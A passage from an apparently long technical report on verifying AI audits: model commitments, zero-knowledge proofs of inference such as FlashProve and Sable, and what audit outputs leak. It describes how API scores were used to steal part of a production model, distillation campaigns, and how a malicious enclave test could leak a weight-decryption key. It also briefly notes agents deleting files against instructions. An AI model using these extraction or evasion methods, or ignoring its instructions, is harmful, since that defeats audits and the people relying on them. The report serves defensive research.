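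The checker needs the model's weights to do this. That is no obstacle for a public model, but if the weights are secret, the checker would have to work inside an enclave or be someone the developer trusts.

Verification is harder for outsiders who see only a model's text output. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared samples from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with samples from Meta's own weights, and found that 11 services gave measurably different answers. This does not mean that 11 companies cheated, because differences in serving software can produce false results in such tests, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found. In that study, the tests also usually missed quantised copies of smaller models. For two of the three models tested in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods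 reliably detected 8-bit copies.

A provider might also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that adjusts for settings that honest providers vary, such as temperature and repetition penalties, then counts the answers that still look odd. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of trials. In one setting, however, it never detected that a tenth of the answers came from the model's previous release. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so ordinary customers could not run it on a model whose weights are secret.

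### Test sets and training data

An auditor can commit to a benchmark in the same way as a developer commits to a model. Before the test, it publishes the root of a Merkle tree of the questions somewhere that will preserve the date, since the root doesn't show when it was made. This shows that the auditor didn't choose the questions after seeing the answers. If a critic later doubts the quality of the benchmark, the auditor can reveal 20 questions picked at random, prove that they are in the tree, and keep the rest hidden. Each question must be hashed with its own secret random number, or people could guess hidden questions and check their guesses against the tree.

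The developer must commit to its model before learning anything about the test questions. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider that had seen the test data first could pass with a model that scored over 99% on the test but below 30% on new examples of the same kind. The commitments and proofs in such an audit can all be valid, because the certified model did answer the test questions correctly. Of the nine published schemes they examined, six were at least partly vulnerable to this. They recommend test data that is independent of both the model and its training data, so auditors need a steady supply of new questions. A double-blind evaluation helps by keeping each set of questions unseen for longer.

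Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer trained its model on a benchmark. The developer commits to a tree of all its training documents, sorted by hash. It can then prove that a document is in the tree by revealing the path to the root, or that a document is absent by revealing the two adjacent entries its hash would fall between. But this works only for exact copies, since a reworded question has a different hash.

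The developer could also leave documents out of the tree. If it trained on ten million documents and committed to all but a thousand, every proof about the tree would still be correct. To rule this out, it would have to prove that training on exactly the listed documents, with the recorded random choices, produces exactly the committed weights, which means checking an entire training run. Luck and colleagues' work suggests that even this would not be enough, because a developer can train a model correctly on data selected to mislead the auditor.

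### Registries and public replay

Bluemke and colleagues proposed a trusted registry of models, audits and findings, where customers could look up which tests a model has passed and check a deployed model against its entry. Their example is a company that builds an education app on a language model and wants a guarantee that this version is approved for use with children. Because developers update models often, the registry would have to support quick new audits after small changes. Publishing the root of a Merkle tree of all entries at regular intervals would reveal if the registry's operator rewrote old ones.

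Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, wants the public to be able to rerun the tests as well. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) observes that the "Model 4.5" people use today may not be the one they use tomorrow, whereas software makers can already publish hashes that identify each component of a release. Under Tang's proposal, developers would include an identity hash in the name of every deployed version and make each version's answers repeatable. An enclave would keep a permanent record of the safety tests, including complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs. The developer would also place an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models had overtaken it on every tracked risk. After the release, anyone could check the hash and replay the tests.

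The first step is feasible on fixed hardware, where Karvonen and colleagues say special software can make a model's answers repeat exactly. It would be harder for providers that run one model on several kinds of chip. For the second step, Tang points to AVERI's test of Gemini, although that test kept most of the evidence private. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI decrypted and graded its run.

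The third step takes the longest. The public might wait years for the weights, and a false safety report could cause harm in the meantime. Still, a developer would have to write its report knowing that outsiders could eventually check it. Replay would also require the auditor to publish its questions, so they could no longer serve as a secret benchmark.

### The right object, and the only one

A commitment shows that an object has not changed since its owner committed to it, but not that the owner chose the right object. Laboratory A can commit to 2 incidents as easily as to 12, and the protocol will then confirm that it used the committed number. More elaborate systems also assume that the commitment is correct. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a model's answers against a commitment to its weights, and assumes that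 this commitment "has been computed correctly".

Somebody therefore has to check that the commitment matches the real data or model. An inspector could compare the incident count with reports that staff signed when the incidents happened. An auditor could choose, without warning, one of the servers that answer customers and hash the model weights on it. Random checks of the answers customers receive serve a similar purpose, and they also make it riskier for a developer to show auditors one model and sell another.

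These checks cover only the systems the auditor knows about. A developer with three models could register one, keep its commitment, and use the other two internally. The registry would look the same if those two models did not exist, so finding undeclared models requires evidence from outside the registry.

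## Output verification: zero-knowledge proofs of answers and benchmark scores

A commitment does not show that a particular answer came from the committed model. In the insurance example, either an enclave or a *zero-knowledge proof* could show this to the customer. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it needs no special hardware.

A picture-book puzzle gives a simple example of a zero-knowledge proof. A girl who has found Wally in a crowded picture can prove it to her brother by covering the page with a much larger sheet of card that has a small hole showing only Wally's face. Her brother can see that Wally is there but doesn't learn where, because the card hides the edges of the page.

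In an audit, the developer is usually the *prover*, and the auditor or customer is the *verifier*. A proof system has *completeness* if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. It has *soundness* if a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts that chance at $2^{-103}$, or about one in $10^{31}$, for a system that proves the answers of language models. Trying many times multiplies the chance by the number of tries, so designers make the chance per try very small.

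*Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim being proved. The usual definition requires that a program without the secret can produce something the verifier cannot tell apart from a real proof. The verifier therefore learns nothing about the secret from a real proof, since the verifier could have run that program instead.

### The statement to prove

Suppose a developer wants to prove that its committed model gave a certain answer. Everyone can see the commitment $\mathsf{com}$, the architecture $A$, the input $x$ and the output $y$. The developer keeps the weights $W$ and the random number $\rho$ that went into the commitment. It proves that it knows some $W$ and $\rho$ for which

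$$\mathsf{com} = H(W, \rho) \quad \text{and} \quad A(W, x) = y.$$

In words, there are weights that open the commitment and make the architecture give this output on this input.

The developer has to show that it *knows* these weights, because showing only that they exist proves very little. A hash is far shorter than the weights, so a huge number of files must share the same hash. Some file that matches the commitment and produces a false answer almost certainly exists, but the customer is protected because the developer cannot find it.

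Most current systems are *zkSNARKs* (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). "Succinct" means the proof is much smaller than the calculation, and "non-interactive" means the developer can publish the proof for anyone to check later. An "argument" is a proof whose soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power.

The statement to be proved is longer for a reply of many tokens. In Solberg's version, the model must have produced each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. Any random choices must follow from a number that the customer helped to set, and the reply must end at a stop token or at the agreed maximum length. Without the last condition, a truncated reply would also count as valid.

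### Turning a forward pass into arithmetic

A *forward pass* is one run of the model from input to output. To prove a forward pass, the developer first converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. Suppose a weight is 0.37 and the value it multiplies is 1.6. In units of 1/128 the weight rounds to 47, and in units of 1/32 the value rounds to 51. Their product is 2,397 in units of 1/4,096, or about 0.585, while the exact product is 0.592. Solberg stores every weight as a whole number between −127 and 127, and the weights in each column share one scale.

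Most of the computation in a forward pass is multiplying weights by *activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and adding up the results. A verifier could repeat this, but would need the weights and about as much computing power as the developer. The *sumcheck protocol* replaces the repetition with a check at a random point.

Take two weights, 3 and 5, and two activations, 2 and 4. The developer claims that 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The line $w(x) = 3 + 2x$ passes through the weights at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and the line $a(x) = 2 + 2x$ passes through the activations. The developer multiplies the lines and sends the result:

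$$p(x) = 6 + 10x + 4x^2.$$

The verifier checks that $p(0) + p(1) = 6 + 20 = 26$. It then picks a random number, say 10, and looks up the values of the two lines at that point. These are $w(10) = 23$ and $a(10) = 22$, and their product, 506, equals $p(10)$.

If the developer had claimed 27, it would have had to send a different curve, and two different quadratic curves meet in at most two points. The verifier in Solberg's system picks from about $2^{124}$ numbers, so it would almost never pick one where the curves meet.

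With longer sums, each round of the protocol halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million products takes 20 rounds. The verifier can learn $w(10)$ without seeing the weights because the commitment has a special form that lets the developer prove the value of $w$ at any requested point. A zero-knowledge system hides even that value by masking it with random numbers.

The model also scales its sums down before passing them on. If it divides 1,000 by 32 and rounds to 31, the developer supplies 31 and the remainder, 8. The proof then shows that 1,000 = 32 × 31 + 8 and that the remainder lies between −16 and 15.

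Softmax needs exponentials, which do not fit into such equations, so the developer and the verifier agree on a table of precomputed values. In units of 1/1,024, the table gives 1,024 for the highest score and 377 for a score one point lower, because $e^{-1}$ is about 0.368. These two scores then receive 73% and 27% of the total, which matches the exact calculation to the nearest percent.

Nobody wants to check billions of table lookups one by one. If the developer used the values $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_N$, and each table entry $v$ occurs $m(v)$ times among them, then

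$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{Z - a_i} = \sum_{v} \frac{m(v)}{Z - v}$$

for every $Z$. A value that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can cancel, and a random choice of $Z$ almost certainly exposes it.

The arithmetic is done modulo a prime number. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because computers handle small numbers quickly. But 38 and 138 are equal modulo 100, so the proof must also show that no value exceeded the range allowed by the prime. Much of Solberg's paper consists of bounds on these values.

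The developer works backwards through the model. Each check turns a claim about a layer's output into a claim about its input, until the only claims left are about the public prompt and the committed weights. The random numbers used in the checks come from a hash of everything sent so far, so the developer has to choose each message before learning the number that will test it.

Each of these steps is simple, but there are many of them. For 4,096 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg's system commits to 117 billion numbers and makes 108 billion table lookups.

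### FlashProve

The first systems of this kind proved the outputs of small image classifiers. zkLLM extended this to language models in 2024. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes close to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Each forward pass produces one new token. A later system that proves whole replies processed 86–174 tokens a minute on one machine.

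Audits were an early aim. ZKAudit, also from 2024, let a developer commit to its training data and weights, prove that the weights came from training on that data, and attach proofs to its answers to an auditor's questions. It handled image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. In the same year, South and colleagues combined proofs of single outputs into a certificate that a model with secret weights had reached a stated test score. Proving the training of a large language model is still a long way off. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one step of fine-tuning for models with 3–13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

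Anthropic released a much faster system, FlashProve, in November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by a team from Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that it uses only some of its weights, about 17 billion, for each token.

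Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve's prover handled about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and requires neither a GPU nor the model's weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only previous proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

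Some of the speed comes from proving many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists 111 tokens a second for batches of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request, so a customer who wants one proof would wait about a minute. Proving is also faster because the work grows with the model's 17 billion active parameters instead of the full 400 billion. One GPU is enough because the weights stream to it from ordinary memory a layer at a time, although the machine needs about 290 GB of that memory.

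Proving an answer still takes far more GPU time than generating it. FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time on average as a standard server running the model on eight H100s, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the baseline as the time to read a prompt, which is the fast part of a model's work. In Solberg's tests of a smaller model, a server read 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds and then took about 0.6 seconds to write 15 more. For a long reply, proving would therefore take less than 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use.

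The provider also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the model. The scheme that hides the weights supports only a limited number of proofs, so one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. An auditor would never get near that limit, but a popular chat service would have to renew its commitment often.

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Since Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's main security guarantees (completeness, soundness and zero knowledge) in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the everyday C++ verifier on every test proof.

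These proofs apply to the protocol as written in Lean. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the running code, so somebody has to compare them by hand. None of the prover has been formally verified. A bug in the prover should not let a false answer through, because the verifier would reject the proof, but it could expose the weights if the prover failed to hide them properly.

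Solberg points out that under FlashProve's default policy, a proof covers one output token, the model's most likely next token after the text in the request. An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply, but it accepts tokens that would fail the default policy's stricter test. Solberg also notes that FlashProve does not check the random sampling that chat services normally use, and that it accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

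### From single answers to a benchmark score

An auditor could use FlashProve to prove a score on a multiple-choice test:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model. The auditor publishes a commitment to the questions and the answer key.
2. The auditor sends the questions. The developer returns a one-token answer to each, with a proof.
3. The auditor checks every proof against the committed model and the right question. A question without a valid proof counts as wrong, so the developer gains nothing by leaving out its failures.
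4. The auditor compares the answers with the key and publishes the score.

If the auditor also publishes the questions, the key and the proofs, anyone can repeat the last two steps. FlashProve reports no such test, but its measurements allow an estimate for 1,000 questions. The estimate assumes that every question fills the 1,024-token limit, the developer proves them in batches of 24, and the default policy applies. One proof then covers the one token each answer needs.

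| | One question | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Proving, on one H100 | 9.2 seconds | 2.6 hours |
| Size of the proofs | 18.78 MB | 19 GB |
| Checking, one processor thread | 21 seconds | 5.8 hours |

Processing the same questions without proofs would take about two minutes of GPU time. The proofs take far more, but at $3 per GPU-hour they would cost about $8, which is very little for an audit. Checking them could be quicker than the table suggests. Using 24 threads on one proof saves only four seconds, so a machine with enough memory should instead check 24 proofs at once and could finish in about 15 minutes.

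Proving a score takes much more compute if the test needs written answers. Under the default policy, a 500-token answer needs 500 proofs, so 1,000 questions of the same length as before would take nearly 1,300 GPU-hours. The optional policy would avoid most of this computation by using a looser check, but the question and answer together would still have to fit into 1,024 tokens. That limit excludes most tests of AI agents, which may work for hours on a single task.

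The written answers also have to be graded. If another model grades them, the public would need proofs of its grading too, or would have to trust whoever ran it.

The procedure protects the developer's weights but not the auditor's questions, which the developer still receives. For a double-blind evaluation, the parties could run the prover inside an enclave. If someone broke into the enclave, the weights and questions might leak, but a false answer would still fail the check. With an enclave alone, the intruder may also be able to forge the result.

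Readers of a secret benchmark have a further problem. They cannot check 1,000 proofs without the questions, so they depend on the auditor's count. A single proof could cover the count as well. Its statement would be that the committed weights, questions and answer key give the score

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \mathbf{1}[A(W, x_i) = k_i],$$

where $k_i$ is the right answer to question $i$ and the bracket counts as 1 when the model gives it. The public would then see two commitments, a score and a proof.

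A *recursive* proof would make this more practical. It shows that the verifier's program accepted all the other proofs, so one short proof could replace 19 GB of them. Solberg has built the hashing part of such a system and estimates that it would add 6% to the time for a 4,096-token proof. The rest of the verifier's arithmetic and the zero-knowledge layers are still missing.

### The model proved and the model served

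Commercial services run floating-point models, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes that their answers can vary even at temperature 0. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one result, so FlashProve and Sable replace the original model with an integer version and prove that version's calculations. The score in such a proof therefore belongs to the integer version, not to the original model.

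The two versions often choose different tokens. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer version of Maverick disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the 4-bit weights the team started from. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, disagreed with the original at 13.7% of positions. Longer replies are less likely to match. If 6.8% of tokens differed at random, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match completely.

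Test scores change less than this suggests, perhaps because many of the changed tokens only affect the wording. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's integer versions came within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An auditor could accept a gap of this size when comparing two models that score ten points apart, but not when checking that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests.

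A provider can close the gap by serving the integer model. Customers then get the model the auditor tested, but it may be less accurate and slower. Solberg's integer server took about 1.9 seconds to process 4,096 input tokens and generate 16, while a well-tuned ordinary server took about 1.1 seconds for nearly the same work.

If the provider keeps using the floating-point model to generate replies and proves them afterwards, some honest replies will not match the integer version's output and will have no valid proof. The customer cannot tell this from cheating, and the missing proof can leak information about the model.

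### Cheaper and looser checks

In FlashProve-Next, Song wants to prove what the service actually runs. Song is an independent researcher and, despite the project's name, not part of Anthropic's team. The server runs as usual in floating point while a background program records the calculation. The provider commits to the record, and the proof covers only a random sample of it. Each sampled step starts from the numbers the server used and allows for the rounding error that step could produce, so errors do not build up from layer to layer as they do between an integer model and the original. Song found no false alarms in about 3.8 million checks of honest calculations.

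If a fraction $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, $k$ random samples catch it with probability

$$1 - (1 - \sigma)^k.$$

When half the work is wrong, ten random samples all miss the errors about once in a thousand times. Song uses 105 samples for each of three groups by default, which leaves a margin for providers that make many attempts. The prompt and the reply form separate groups because a 500-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt accounts for only about 5% of the computation, and random samples from the whole would rarely fall in it.

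In exchange, Song's proof gives a weaker guarantee. By default, it guarantees only that less than half of the calculation in each group is wrong and that less than half of the tokens break the sampling rule. That should catch a provider that answers with a cheaper model, since nearly everything would then be wrong, but it doesn't suit an auditor who needs every answer to be exact. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes the proof take 6.6 times as much work.

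The prototype also still requires a lot of computation. Song reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof about a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, in a faster mode with a weaker security target. The argument that this mode keeps the weights secret is also incomplete. The idea addresses a weakness of FlashProve, but the evidence so far comes mostly from models hundreds of times smaller than Maverick.

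*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reduces the computation much further. The provider commits to every activation in the calculation. The verifier picks one activation in the last layer and recomputes it from the activations that feed into it. It then picks one of those and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Checking scattered activations would work less well, because differences between models mostly show up in the late layers.

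This reduces the provider's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. But the guarantee depends on the observation that two models which behave very differently also differ along most such paths. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama 2, the check always distinguished such models. The guarantee is weaker for a model that has been altered only slightly, and the check reveals real weights and activations to the verifier. The paper recommends it for providers that answer many queries and face a penalty if caught. It also describes a method that uses two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest, and asks them a short series of questions to find the step where their calculations first differ.

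Sable checks every step at the expense of secrecy. On one GPU, it proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. Proving takes about 50 times as long as Solberg's server takes for the same work. The proof covers the whole reply, including random sampling and the stopping point, and Solberg has tested texts of up to 16,384 tokens. At the 4,096-token rate, a benchmark of 1,000 questions of that length would take about 26 GPU-hours and cost $64.

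Each of Sable's proofs reveals a small piece of the model's weights, and anyone with about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. A customer could use it to check that a hosting company is running the open model it advertises.

*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer's computation separately and links the proofs with hashes, so many machines can produce them in parallel. An auditor with a limited budget can concentrate on some layers, but then has no proof for the others.

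Another shortcut builds on the secure multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption used to hide the questions. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds a check that requires computing only a few extra tokens. The check's strength depends on the privacy method, which also accounts for most of the running time and can take minutes per token. The check therefore makes sense where the auditor would use that method anyway.

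### What a valid proof leaves open

All these methods check that an answer came from a given calculation, but not that the answer is true. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the developer can prove that the model produced that answer just as well as if it had correctly given Canberra.

A proof of a benchmark score can establish that a model's answers matched the answer key on 940 of 1,000 questions, but not that the key is right or that the questions measure anything important. It also cannot rule out that the developer trained the model on the questions. The proofs for Luck and colleagues' model, which scored 99%, were also valid.

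A proof applies only to the exact text that went into the model. Solberg insists that the customer receive all of it, including any system prompt the provider adds. A developer that wants to keep its system prompt secret needs a proof that covers a committed prompt, as Song's design does. Otherwise an auditor might hold a valid proof about the bare model while customers use it with different instructions.

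Proofs are also a poor measure of how much computation a company has done. Anthropic suggests that they could help regulators confirm that a provider's chips are running approved models, as part of rules that limit the pace of AI development. But Song notes that a proof shows that the provider has a correct record, not which GPU did what. A provider may reuse a proof when a customer repeats a question. This doesn't harm the customer, but it means that a regulator cannot measure work by counting proofs. The proofs also contain nothing about other jobs on the same chips. A regulator would need separate evidence, such as power readings or records from the chips, to learn whether a data centre that serves an approved model is also training a new one.

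The zero-knowledge property applies only to the proofs, so someone who collects 1,000 proved answers learns nothing about the weights from the proofs but may still learn a good deal from the answers.

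## Output privacy: what audit results reveal about a model

The total length of a set of answers limits how much they can reveal. An answer of $b$ bits can take $2^b$ forms, so $k$ such answers can take $2^{kb}$ forms together. A rival who uses the answers to guess a secret can make only one guess for each combined form, so the answers multiply the chance of guessing right by at most $2^{kb}$. In this sense, they reveal at most $kb$ bits.

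A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit, so 1,000 of them reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 6.4 trillion bits at 16 bits per weight. The results reveal less than a six-billionth of that amount, no matter how someone analyses them.

Other kinds of results have more room. The table gives the limit for a test of 1,000 questions, assuming 500-token replies, 16-bit scores and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, as in Alibaba's small Qwen3 models:

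| What leaves the test | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| One pass or fail for the whole test | 1 bit |
| The number of right answers | 10 bits |
| A pass or fail for each question | 1,000 bits |
| The full reply to each question | 8.6 million bits |
| The replies, with the model's score for every possible token at each step | 1.2 trillion bits |

The limit applies to the number of bits, regardless of their importance. One bit can reveal whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, which may be the most sensitive fact in the audit. Seven bits can reveal how many layers a model has, if it has fewer than 128. If a company secretly built its model from one of 1,000 public models, ten bits are enough to identify which one.

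Audit results can also expose an entire model by leaking only a short key. Suppose a malicious test program inside an enclave obtains the 256-bit key that decrypts the weights. It could report the key as a series of 256 passes and fails, and anyone with a copy of the encrypted weights could then read the whole model. This is one reason to review the test code beforehand, and for the sandbox in Schnabl and colleagues' design to release only a single overall result.

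The limit also covers only the signals that someone thought to count. Customers can see, for example, how long a reply is and when it arrives. As Song notes, commercial APIs also report how many reasoning tokens a model used, so customers learn how long the hidden reasoning is.

### How output scores exposed a model's width

The scores in the last row of the table contain a lot of repetition, which can reveal part of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this repetition to recover the final layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They call this the first attack to extract precise information of this kind from a commercial language model that outsiders can only query.

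The final layer turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The length of that list, called the model's *width*, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues give widths of 4,096 to 8,192 for Llama models with vocabularies of 32,000 tokens.

In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, every list of scores is a mixture of two fixed lists, say (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3). One prompt might give twice the first list plus the second, which is (2, 1, 5, 5). Another might give the first plus three times the second, which is (1, 3, 5, 10). Any later list will be a mixture of these two results, such as their sum, (3, 4, 10, 15). An outsider who never sees a list that breaks this pattern can conclude that the width is 2.

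The same thing happened in a test on Pythia-1.4B, a full-size open model, where the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048, the model's width. The lists also reveal the final layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

Finding only the width cost even less, about $1 for ada and $2 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the full final layers of both models would cost another $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it.

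A model's width is often a good clue to its total size, which companies had begun to keep secret. But the final layer contains only a small part of the weights, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

Neither OpenAI nor Google showed users the full list of scores. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed it by combining two ordinary API features, and both companies changed their APIs after hearing about the attack. Blocking requests that use both features would make the attack ten times as expensive. Adding enough noise to the scores would stop the attack but could make the model less useful. The researchers also suggested padding the final layer with fake dimensions, so that a model of width 768 would appear to have a width of 1,024.

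Bucknall and colleagues explain that seeing the probability of each token reduces the random variation in test results, so an auditor doesn't have to ask the same question many times. Some standard measures of accuracy cannot be calculated without these probabilities. If the test runs in an enclave, the program can use the full lists of probabilities internally and release only an average, which gives the auditor most of the statistical benefit without showing anyone the lists.

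### Copying what a model can do

A rival can benefit from a model without having its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes *distillation* as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Rivals can distill them too, and *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that this takes only standard training tools and no knowledge of the target's architecture.

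Hiding the scores does little to prevent this. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, raising its test score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They treated that gain as a company's private skill and tried to teach it to a copy of the original model.

A student trained only on the teacher's top token scores recovered 12% of the gain, while one trained on the scores for every token recovered 56%. A student trained on the teacher's written solutions recovered 96%, for a test score of about 43%. The student trained on every token's score had closed 99% of the gap between its scores and the teacher's, so a student can closely match a model's scores without acquiring all of its skill.

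The teacher and student started as the same 0.6-billion-parameter model, which probably made copying easier than it would be for a rival starting from a different model. The ranking of the results still matters for audits, because withholding the scores protects the architecture but leaves most of the skill open to copying from the text of the replies.

Companies have reported large-scale distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions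 of tokens from American models. The agencies said DeepSeek had used such data to train its R1 and V3 models.

At this scale, the limit on bits offers little protection. If the 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they could carry about 2.6 trillion bits, more than a 400-billion-parameter model takes up at 4 bits per weight. The written replies in a 1,000-question audit could carry about 1/300,000 as many bits. An auditor who keeps those replies has some useful training examples, but nothing close to a copy of the model.

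Distillers most want the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports results from Anthropic's own evaluation. Models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while those trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

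OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* likewise treats exact reasoning as something to protect. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's testers extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts and from GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.2%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Both companies have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and these figures are their own. But Nie and colleagues, who worked on an open model, also found that written solutions transfer the most skill.

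These defences make auditing harder. O'Shei objects that the reasoning often contains the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong, so people who supervise AI agents need to see it. Auditors need to see it too. A final answer may show that an agent deleted a file, while the reasoning may show whether it misunderstood the instruction or ignored it. A summary written by another model could leave out the sentence that shows which of these happened.

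An auditor who secretly tests a service as an ordinary customer may also look like a distiller. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query in an extraction campaign looks plausible by itself, and that only many queries together raise suspicion. A long audit produces a similar pattern. The three US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so a company that followed this advice and mistook an auditor for a distiller would give the auditor false data. A proof that the answer came from the committed model would expose the change, unless the commitment included the step that altered the answer.

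### Differential privacy

Statisticians have long had to publish totals without exposing the people counted in them. Suppose a chatbot company reports that 412 users received advice about self-harm last month, then publishes the same count with one particular user left out. If the second count is 411, anyone who compares the two can tell that this user received the advice, though neither total reveals it alone.

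*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of a query. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let $M$ be a method that answers a query with some randomness. The method is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible results $S$. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.105, so no result is more than 10.5% likelier with a person's record than without it. Someone who thought it equally likely that the person was in the data or not could become at most 52.5% sure.

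The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise whose typical size is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the standard deviation of the error is about 14. An error of that size hardly matters for a count of a million, but it's a serious problem if an auditor is looking for a harm that affected nine people.

Privacy loss adds up when people ask more than one question. Each answer can multiply the ratio of probabilities by $e^{0.1}$, so 100 answers can multiply it by

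$$\left(e^{0.1}\right)^{100} = e^{100 \times 0.1} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000.$$

The total loss is 10, and the observer who began 50% sure could now be 99.995% sure. For example, an auditor who requests the same count 100 times can average the answers. This reduces the standard error from about 14 to 1.4, which is almost small enough to detect a difference of one person.

A more careful calculation brings the total down to about 6.3 if the parties accept a failure probability of roughly one in a million, but that is still a weak guarantee. To keep the simple total at 1, each of the 100 queries could use only 0.01, and the typical error in each count would rise to about 141. The data's owner therefore sets a *privacy budget*, and the auditor has to decide which questions to use it on.

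LinkedIn used such budgets when it let outside researchers study its recommendation system. OpenDP, which develops open-source software for differential privacy, reports that the dataset had about 70 million rows, each giving the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. The researchers sent queries remotely, and LinkedIn's data managers set a budget for each one. With so many rows, the noise would barely affect a general pattern, but it could hide a problem confined to a small group.

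A row in that dataset represents a session, and one person can have many sessions. If someone accounts for 50 rows, a loss of 0.1 per row can add up to 5 for that person. Whoever sets the budget has to decide whether to protect rows or people, and may have to limit how many rows each person contributes.

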